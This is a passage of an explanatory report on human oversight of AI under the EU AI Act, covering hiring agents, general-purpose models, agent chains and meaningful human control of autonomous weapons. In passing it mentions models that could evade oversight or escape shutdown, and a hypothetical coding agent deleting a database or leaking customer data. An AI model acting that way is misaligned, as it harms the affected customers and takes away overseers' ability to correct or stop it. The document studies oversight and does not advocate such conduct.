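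The technical standards may also emphasize autonomy more than capability. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and its adaptiveness during operation. Adaptiveness is closer to capability than autonomy is, but a very capable model that never changes after release isn't adaptive in this sense.

### What the employer must staff

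A provider can supply a stop button, but Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use.

Article 26 doesn't mention time, but the "necessary support" it requires for reviewers seems to include enough time to read a CV, even if the provider's instructions don't specify how long. An employer whose reviewer is competent, trained and free to overrule the agent might argue that it can decide how many applications she handles. Article 26 partly supports this argument, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. But the deployer has that freedom for the purpose of carrying out the provider's oversight measures. If the instructions call for three minutes on each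 close case, the employer can choose who does the work and when, but it can't cut the time to 18 seconds.

The employer must also monitor the agent and act on what it finds. Suppose the evening chart shows that the agent, used as instructed, rejected every woman who applied that day. The employer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it. The Act puts this duty on the company, so the employee needs either the power to suspend the agent herself or someone with that power whom she can reach that evening.

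The employer must keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, and inform staff and their representatives before using one on staff at work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has a checklist that goes further. The law firm DLA Piper reports that the checklist covers escalation procedures, performance indicators, appeals and root-cause analysis after failures.

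Some employers will have the duties of both provider and deployer. An organisation that creates an agent to sift CVs can become its provider, according to Data Protection Report. An employer that builds its own hiring tool on a general-purpose model may therefore have to design the human oversight as well as assign people to carry it out.

Breaching either set of duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the penalty provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* page. Three per cent is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

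The penalty provision lists the deployer's duties under Article 26 by number, but covers Article 14 indirectly, by listing the provider's obligations under Article 16. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* quotes Article 16 as requiring providers to make their systems comply with the section of the Act that contains Article 14.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them shortly before then. Unlike the package that would change Article 22 of the GDPR, this regulation is already law. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their role in a regulated product, such as a medical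 device.

The rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer that buys a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties, provided that the design stays much the same. Providers of AI products often replace the underlying model, so whether a stronger model counts as a significant change in design could become important.

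The Omnibus also softened the more general duty to ensure that staff who work with AI have enough AI literacy. Organisations now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy instead. Article 26 separately requires training for overseers, so an employer can't rely on the softer duty when training its reviewers.

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it has its system legally presumed to comply. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had been published.

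The draft European standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards institute published it on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Oversight was originally part of prEN 18229-1, along with logging and transparency, but that draft now covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Older guides still refer to prEN 18229-1 for oversight.

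The new draft looks much more practical than Article 14. The table of contents from DIN includes sections on how quickly a person must be able to react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, and how to handle overload. Other sections cover tests for automation bias and limits on the risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. Those limits might stop providers from relying on instructions alone. For biometric matches, the draft covers ways to keep reviewers independent and block unreviewed results.

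The section on overload could help our employee most, but DIN describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft can direct a provider to work out how many cases a reviewer can handle, but the employer still has to pay for enough reviewers.

The final version of the oversight standard may arrive quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets them skip the formal vote on a standard after a positive public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then wait for the next version. If the oversight draft follows this procedure, providers could gain the presumption of compliance from a text with known faults. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around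 development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Official guidance is also incomplete. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. The Omnibus confirms that the Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26.

### Spain's guide to compliance

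Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published the most detailed guide to compliance so far (AESIA, 2025). It turns Article 14 into specific tasks and works through two invented cases, an insulin pump and a system that proposes how much aid to give families. The guide isn't binding, and the agency plans to revise it.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. For example, a doctor would approve each insulin dose before the patient takes it, and an official would approve each family's aid. The agency is wary of review after the fact because some harm to people's rights is hard to reverse. Its recommendation goes further than Article 14, which requires that a person be able to intervene. But AESIA accepts that approving every action is often impossible at high volume.

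The guide's most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong results in a test environment so the deployer can see whether its staff notice. For example, the insulin pump might propose a dangerous dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose. AESIA wants this mode kept out of live use, where someone could act on a planted error.

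Our employer could plant 20 bad rejections among old applications and ask the employee to find them at her normal speed. If she found 14, her measured success rate would be 70 per cent, but with so few errors her true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. With 200 planted errors and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 63 to 76 per cent. She may also look harder when she knows it is a test, so the result would probably overstate how well she does in everyday work. Even so, a poor result would be strong evidence that 18 seconds isn't enough.

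AESIA also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person decided. These records would show how often the employee overrules the agent, which a court might also want to know in a dispute over Article 22. The guide lists 32 documents, most of them for either the provider or the deployer. Its training plans emphasize new versions of the model, which is a sensible way to handle growing capability, though Article 14 does not explicitly mention it.

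A company could produce all 32 documents and still have a reviewer who catches few errors. The forced-error test comes closer than anything else on AESIA's list to measuring whether oversight works.

### Who takes the blame?

Suppose the agent rejects a good applicant because of a flaw that nobody could have spotted from the CV or the ranking, and the records show that the employee clicked "approve". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes her position. A person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for what it did, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from several high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and also helped to coin a closely related term, "liability sponge".

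Article 14 could expose more people to blame when an AI system fails. The Act requires an overseer, a way to override the system and a way to stop it, and each of these makes it easier to argue after a failure that the overseer should have acted. According to Universiteit Leiden, Fink cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. If the overseer doesn't improve decisions, the company may have gained little except someone to blame. DLA Piper describes how this can happen when a policy document promises a person in the loop, but the actual process gives that person little time, information or authority and treats the system's recommendation as the default.

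AESIA's guide shifts responsibility to the individual when it explains automation bias, stating that final responsibility "is inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". Article 14 contains no such rule. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias.

That is also the best reply to the objection. The Act gives its duties to organisations. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the deployer must supply competent people with the authority and support they need. These organisations face the fines if they fail, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 penalises the overseer. An employer that blamed its reviewer for a mistake she had 18 seconds to catch would come close to admitting its own breach. The provider couldn't use her presence to excuse bad data either, since the Act requires good data with or without human oversight.

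The reply is convincing about whom a regulator should fine. It is less help to the employee if she is dismissed or sued under national law, because the Act gives her no immunity. Her best defence would be evidence that nobody in her position could have caught the error, such as the logs, her training record and the results of forced-error tests. Her employer holds nearly all of this evidence, and Article 26 may require it to keep the logs for only six months.

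## How does the AI Act treat general-purpose models and AI agents?

The company that sells the hiring agent probably didn't train the AI model inside it. A few large developers sell access to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and thousands of other companies build products on them. The same model may rank job applicants for one customer and write advertisements or repair software for another. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent runs on another company's model, the AI Act regulates both the agent and the model, and gives their providers different duties.

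According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. For most systems, the risk class depends on the use. Article 14 is one of the rules for systems, so the duty to provide for human oversight depends on what a system is for. Developers of more capable models have extra duties, but these don't include having a person supervise what the model does for an employer.

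### How a use becomes high-risk

Article 6 makes a system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex III is exhaustive, so a use that neither annex covers isn't high-risk, regardless of how much damage it could do.

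Under Annex III, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider has to determine the class before selling the system, so a hiring agent can be high-risk before it reads any CVs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant", so adding a human reviewer can't change the class.

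The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 July, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for adopting a final version, which may differ from the draft. The final guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow them.

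### Exemptions for minor tasks

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it plays only a minor part. Article 6(3) allows this when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Any one of these grounds is enough, but the European Commission reads them narrowly and in light of a general condition that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

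In recruitment, the draft would exempt software that schedules interviews, thanks applicants by name for applying, or checks an official register to confirm that a candidate is a qualified lawyer. It wouldn't exempt software that scores people or sorts their documents into "useful" and "less useful". Our employer could therefore put its 400 daily CVs into a searchable database without triggering Article 14, but ranking them with the software would trigger it. A tool that turns a recruiter's list of qualifications into a job description would be exempt unless it also chose the qualifications, because that choice affects who has a chance of being hired.

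The hiring agent would also fail because no exemption is available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their likely performance at work. An agent can hardly rank applicants without profiling them.

Human involvement plays a small role here, in helping to show that a task is only preparatory. If a recruiter reads every CV in full and the software just converts them to one format, the recruiter's work is evidence that the software doesn't shape the decision. But a provider can't get an exemption by adding a compulsory human sign-off to software that ranks people. The Commission's draft gives the example of a background-check system that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. Recruiters formally review the files, but an applicant labelled "high risk" may drop out before anyone opens their file. The draft classes this system as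 high-risk.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. They must record their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can check the result and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. Providers are also likely to make honest mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. That study dates from 2023, before the Act's text was final, so the guidelines may have cleared up some of those cases.

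### Agents that work in teams

The European Commission would treat several agents as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, so a provider could not avoid Article 14 by dividing the work and presenting each part as a minor task. For example, one agent might extract qualifications from CVs, another might compare them with the job description, and a third might rank the results. The draft expressly applies this rule to agents that coordinate through linked actions. A calendar tool that books the interviews could stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and feeds nothing into the ranking.

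If Article 14 applies to the whole chain, the employee must be able to understand and stop all of it, not just the agent that displays the final list. If the extracting agent recorded foreign degrees as missing, for example, the ranking would look sensible given that data, and she would find the mistake only if the software let her trace a low position back to the extraction step.

### Systems sold for every purpose

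Many companies have a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot instead of a dedicated hiring agent, and a manager can paste in 20 CVs and ask for a ranking. If the provider presents such a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the whole system high-risk.

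This applies particularly where those uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". Terms of service that ban use in recruitment don't protect a provider whose advertisements show a manager ranking candidates. DLA Piper reads the passage as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment and legal work.

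Capability therefore matters even though the test is based on use. It isn't foreseeable that a system that can barely summarise a page will be used to rank job applicants or assess evidence for a judge. As models improve, more of the uses in Annex III become feasible, so a provider that wants to stay outside the high-risk rules has to exclude more uses in both its marketing and its contracts. But once it has excluded them all, moving to a much stronger model doesn't make its system high-risk, as long as it describes the new system just as narrowly.

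A provider that excludes a use can shift its duties to the customer. Under Article 25, anyone takes on the provider's duties if they change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, substantially modify a high-risk system, or put their own name on one. If the assistant's provider has clearly excluded recruitment and our employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer probably becomes the provider as well as the deployer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle whether typing a request into a chat window is enough to change a system's purpose.

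The Digital Omnibus amended Article 25 to require the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. But as Gardhouse and colleagues note, these duties don't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. This exemption is fair to a provider that gave a warning, but it leaves the applicants' protection dependent on a company that may never have designed an AI system and may not know that it counts as a provider.

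### One model, three jobs

Suppose the employer buys three products that run on the same general-purpose model. One drafts letters to customers, one ranks job applicants, and one is a coding agent that changes the company's production software, the live software its customers and staff depend on. Each provider accurately describes its product as intended only for that job.

| Job | Does Article 14 apply? | Reason | What could change the answer |
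|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters to customers | No | Annex III doesn't list it | The same system also does something on the list, such as assessing who can have credit |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment, and a ranking influences who gets the job | Very little, and certainly not a human reviewer |
| Changing production software | Usually not | Annex III doesn't list it | The agent acts as a safety component of critical infrastructure |

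The letter-writing product still has to follow the Act's transparency rules, which apply to systems that generate content or interact with people. If it drafted rejection letters to applicants, whether Article 14 applied would depend on who had decided to reject them. Polishing a letter after a recruiter has rejected someone would probably count as improving completed human work. But if the ranking agent writes and sends the rejection, the letter is part of a high-risk system, which a person must be able to stop.

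One example in the draft is almost identical to the ranking product. The tool names the "top 5 candidates" for recruiters, who are free to override it. The European Commission classes it as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

The coding agent could do the company more damage than either of the others. Nannini and colleagues describe coding agents that write and test code, commit it to a shared repository and monitor the systems that release it. They list the transparency rules as relevant, along with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act if the code ends up in digital products, but they don't list the high-risk rules. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to be watching if the agent deletes the company's customer database. The company may well have someone watching anyway, because it would bear much of the loss.

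The category of critical infrastructure is too narrow to change this for most companies. In the draft, an AI system counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm or damage and a member state has officially identified its operator as critical. Software that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre qualifies, but software that predicts network load, manages fault reports or is used solely for cybersecurity doesn't. A coding agent that updates a cloud company's customer software would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if it could take thousands of businesses offline, because its job isn't to prevent physical harm.

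One reason to cover the ranking but not the code is that the employer has a strong incentive to protect its own servers, but much less to protect 390 applicants it will never meet. The draft also justifies the recruitment rules partly by the imbalance of power between employers and applicants. But customers who lose their data when the coding agent fails are in much the same position as those applicants.

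The Commission must review the list in Annex III every year, and it can add uses by delegated act, which doesn't require new legislation from Parliament and the Council. But Article 7 limits additions to uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission could perhaps add coding agents that work on power grids or water systems, but it couldn't add every agent that changes a company's production software, because none of the eight areas is that broad.

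The answers change again if the employer uses one general assistant for all three jobs and its provider advertises it for any task. Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk, and its provider must build it for human oversight however each customer uses it. Read literally, the draft would treat even a company that uses the assistant only to write letters as deploying a high-risk system, so the company would need a trained overseer. A sensible authority would ask for very little oversight of the letters, since Article 14 ties the measures to risk and context. But the provider's marketing would still determine whether the duty applied at all, even if the model and the letter were the same.

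### What a more capable model triggers

The company that trained the model is subject to a capability test. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, would reach that threshold in less than 12 days.

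Training compute is only a proxy for capability, but developers can calculate it in advance. A developer that expects a model to cross the compute threshold must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Regulators can therefore learn about a model before anyone has decided how to use it.

The threshold can also become a less accurate proxy over time, because the definition changes with the most advanced models while the number stays fixed until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations may be well behind the best models and still fall under the presumption, unless its developer persuades the Commission that it is an exception. Better training methods could also let a smaller model match the best ones without crossing the threshold.

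The Commission can bring such a smaller model under the rules by designating it, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the size of the model and its training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. Autonomy or tool use can be decisive, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. Autonomy here means a capability of the model, so letting the coding agent release changes without approval wouldn't alter the model's legal class.

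A developer whose model carries systemic risk has extra duties under Article 55. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These rules have applied since August 2025, more than two years before Article 14 will apply to hiring agents.

The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 companies that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. Developers may use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but regulators don't have to presume that a developer who follows it complies. Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code does create a legal presumption of compliance, but the European Parliament's timeline says that only harmonised standards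 do, and that the Commission hadn't requested any for models by October 2026. Article 55 supports the Parliament's version.

The chapter requires developers to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. They must test the model with tools as well as with single questions, because it may be able to do more when it can take a series of actions. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers linked to the model's capabilities and a safety margin that allows for future improvements. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

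These duties scale with capability. A model that gets better at evading human oversight should need stronger safeguards even if nobody has found a new use for it. But the four risks don't include unfair hiring, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the rules for models may not cover discrimination if regulators attribute it to how customers use a model. A rejected job applicant therefore depends mainly on the rules for AI systems for protection.

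### Who has to watch the model?

The Code requires developers to put people in charge of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities developers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

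"Risk oversight" here means overseeing how the developer manages its risks. A senior manager there might delay the release of a model that could escape human control, but would never see the employer's rankings or the coding agent's changes. Neither Article 55 nor the Code assigns anyone to supervise a customer's use of the model.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Code treats weak human oversight as a source of systemic risk but doesn't discuss specific ways to control agents, such as emergency stops in the model itself. It lists broad types of safeguard for agents and leaves developers to decide which ones suit.

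Much then depends on whether the AI Office can check those decisions. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff for all its work, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 in its AI safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for the Office's senior technical roles at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

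### Can anyone follow and stop an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that it is technically feasible to stop or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast for a person to follow, especially when several interact, and their reasoning is hard to understand. An automatic cut-off works only if somebody has specified its triggers in advance, and restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to.

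In late 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* as an experiment. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Someone could easily have set a cut-off for losses, but few people would have thought to set one for orders of live fish. A person who read the orders before they went out would have caught both problems. A person can use the stop button in Article 14 without a list of triggers, but only if they notice the problem in time.

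The objection is more serious for some jobs than for others. The hiring agent is easy to stop, because the provider can hold its letters until the evening, which only makes the applicants wait. Its rankings are harder to follow, because the employee can read the reasons it gives but can't tell whether they actually produced the ranking. Engineers can read the code that the coding agent writes and often restore an earlier version, but they can't recover a database that had no backup or take back customer data that the agent has sent to a stranger. Irreversible actions are therefore a bigger problem for the coding agent, which usually doesn't need an overseer under Article 14.

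For high-risk uses, Article 14 may be strict rather than naive, since it can be read as keeping agents that nobody can oversee off the market. To comply, a provider could limit its agent to reversible actions, or make it wait for approval before taking any others. Gardhouse and colleagues object that such oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work independently. In hiring, the law seems to require oversight despite these drawbacks. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It is unclear whether regulators will keep such agents off the market.

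### Do deployers and developers have to do enough?

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act binds deployers too weakly, because it gives them no clear duty to carry out complex oversight measures that the provider specifies. This seems overstated, because the Act requires a system's instructions to describe its human oversight measures and requires deployers to follow those instructions.

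The criticism is stronger when the instructions are vague. An instruction to "ensure appropriate human review" might let the employer keep the 18 seconds. Providers have a commercial reason to write vague instructions, because customers prefer products that need fewer staff. A regulator could respond that the provider hasn't specified effective oversight, but it would first have to look at the instructions.

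The hiring agent's provider may itself have too little information. It must enable overseers to understand what the agent can and can't do, which depends largely on a model that another company trained. Developers of general-purpose models have a broad duty to give companies that build on those models the information they need to comply, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider the disclosure rules too general to support hands-on oversight of agents.

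The provider can find out some of this alone. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the provider can run 1,000 old applications through both versions and compare the rankings. That might reveal that the new version penalises career breaks, but it wouldn't explain why or show how the model treats kinds of CV outside that sample. The developer may have relevant test results, but under the Code its detailed report on the model goes to the AI Office. Even a very open developer couldn't supply everything, because some risks arise only once an agent has particular tools and works in a particular setting.

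### The Commission's position on agents

The European Commission says on its help page about AI agents that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents", although agents aren't a separate legal category. The definition of an AI system fits agents well because it refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues regard the lack of a separate category as deliberate, because it saves lawmakers from updating the definition whenever the technology changes.

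Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but they object that its duties don't work well for agents. Meeting the definition of an AI system doesn't resolve that objection, and it isn't enough to bring an agent under Article 14. All three of the employer's products could be AI systems under the Act, but only the one that ranks applicants clearly has to be open to human oversight.

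The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". It may develop further strategies if necessary, and has invited bids for work that includes evaluating agents' safety and security. Providers still need guidance on how one person should oversee a chain of agents.

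## What is meaningful human control, and does it reach beyond weapons?

The AI Act doesn't cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 doesn't protect people whom such a system selects as targets. For weapons, the doctrine of meaningful human control holds that people must keep enough control over a use of force to judge it and answer for it. No weapons treaty contains the phrase, but the debate over it has produced accounts, more detailed than the AI Act's, of what a person must know and be able to do for their involvement to count as control.

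### From a campaign to the UN

In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 published a paper on UK weapons policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. The group wanted them to explain what that meant, and called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. Without the word "meaningful", a soldier who switches a machine on and walks away could count as controlling it.

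In a report to the Human Rights Council the same year, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. Heyns accepted that robots might one day kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers who act out of fear or revenge. His deeper objection was that no human would deliberate before such a killing, and perhaps nobody would be held responsible for it.

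States took up the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. By December 2025, the working draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful" control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has argued that human control should guide the drafting and interpretation of a treaty even if the treaty doesn't explicitly require it.

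### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026 by adopting a set of elements for a possible agreement. These define a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function make no difference. A drone that can find and attack targets by itself would count even if the army bought it for reconnaissance. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider's stated purpose would usually settle such a question.

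The definition is about autonomy, the capability to identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A weapon that recognises vehicles very well but can't fire without a person's command falls outside it. In den Bosch also distinguished between targets that people choose and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. A missile can fall outside the definition if its crew sends it against one formation they have identified, but it falls inside if they send it to attack any tank it finds in a valley.

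But autonomy in this sense is a built-in ability that doesn't depend on permissions. On a natural reading, a weapon would still meet the definition even if an army ordered its crew to approve every shot.

American and Russian diplomats weakened the rest of the text at the last moment by forcing the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Citing the same report, Xinhua's 谭 writes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) that they also removed requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

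Governments interpret even the part on human control differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control" sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria regretted the deletions but still wanted to base a treaty on the text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also judged the text a sufficient foundation.

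The Review Conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with it. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by about two o'clock on the final Saturday morning it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

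States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, and his account of who blocked what rests partly on informal conversations, but others describe the result similarly. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 states parties couldn't agree on a specific mandate for a binding ban.

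Neither the experts' text nor the conference's decision binds any state to keep a human in control of a weapon. Nor does the UN General Assembly resolution that called for work on the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Existing humanitarian law does bind states. In its position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) points out that some rules of that law expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel the attack if it turns out not to be. So the law already requires human judgement about attacks, but it doesn't clearly require a human to approve each target, and states disagree about what limits on autonomous weapons follow from it.

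### Reasons that a machine can respond to

The most influential philosophical account is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar station, and a school bus then stops beside it. The commander now has an overwhelming reason not to strike. If the drone would attack anyway and nobody can call it off, the system fails the condition, even though a human launched it for a lawful purpose.

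The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person, involved in designing or using it, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. An operator with one afternoon's training wouldn't qualify, nor would an engineer who knows the software thoroughly but assumes that any deaths will be the army's responsibility. If only people like these are involved, nobody has meaningful control, however many of them there are.

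Neither condition requires a person to press the button. This is the account's main strength, because it explains how someone can approve a strike without controlling it, and how good design and planning can give people control over a machine they aren't watching. It also makes the account difficult to use as a legal rule. The commander, the manufacturer and the enemy's civilians have different reasons, and somebody has to choose which ones the machine must track. A court would then need evidence of how the machine would have behaved if the facts had been different.

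### Limits that a commander can check

The ICRC's proposals are easier to turn into orders. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. The definition includes landmines, which need no AI. The user of such a weapon doesn't choose, and probably won't know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Any judgement about whether the attack is lawful therefore has to be made in advance and stay correct until the weapon strikes.

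Most of the ICRC's limits help keep that judgement correct. It would ban weapons whose effects a user can't understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. It would restrict all others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to civilian use. A commander's decision to program a weapon to attack the bus could be correct when made but wrong a few hours later. A tank is much less likely to change in this way.

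The ICRC would also limit how long a weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it can strike, and would allow its use only where no civilians are present. If civilian vehicles enter an area at a steady rate per square kilometre, a weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter 6,000 times as many of them as one that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes.

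Finally, the ICRC wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it in time, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, it wants the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use already have a human on the loop in this way, except mines. A weapon's speed doesn't excuse a lack of supervision. If an army could feasibly use a slower weapon that lets someone intervene to spare civilians, the existing rules on precautions may require it to do so.

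These limits are an example of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which people set the boundaries before the machine acts. But an enemy that accepts no such limits can search a larger area for longer, and a ban on targeting people would rule out many of the uses that armies now want. The experts' July draft had already dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, and it never contained a ban on targeting people.

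### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US standard gives the armed forces much more discretion. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban these weapons or require anyone to approve each target.

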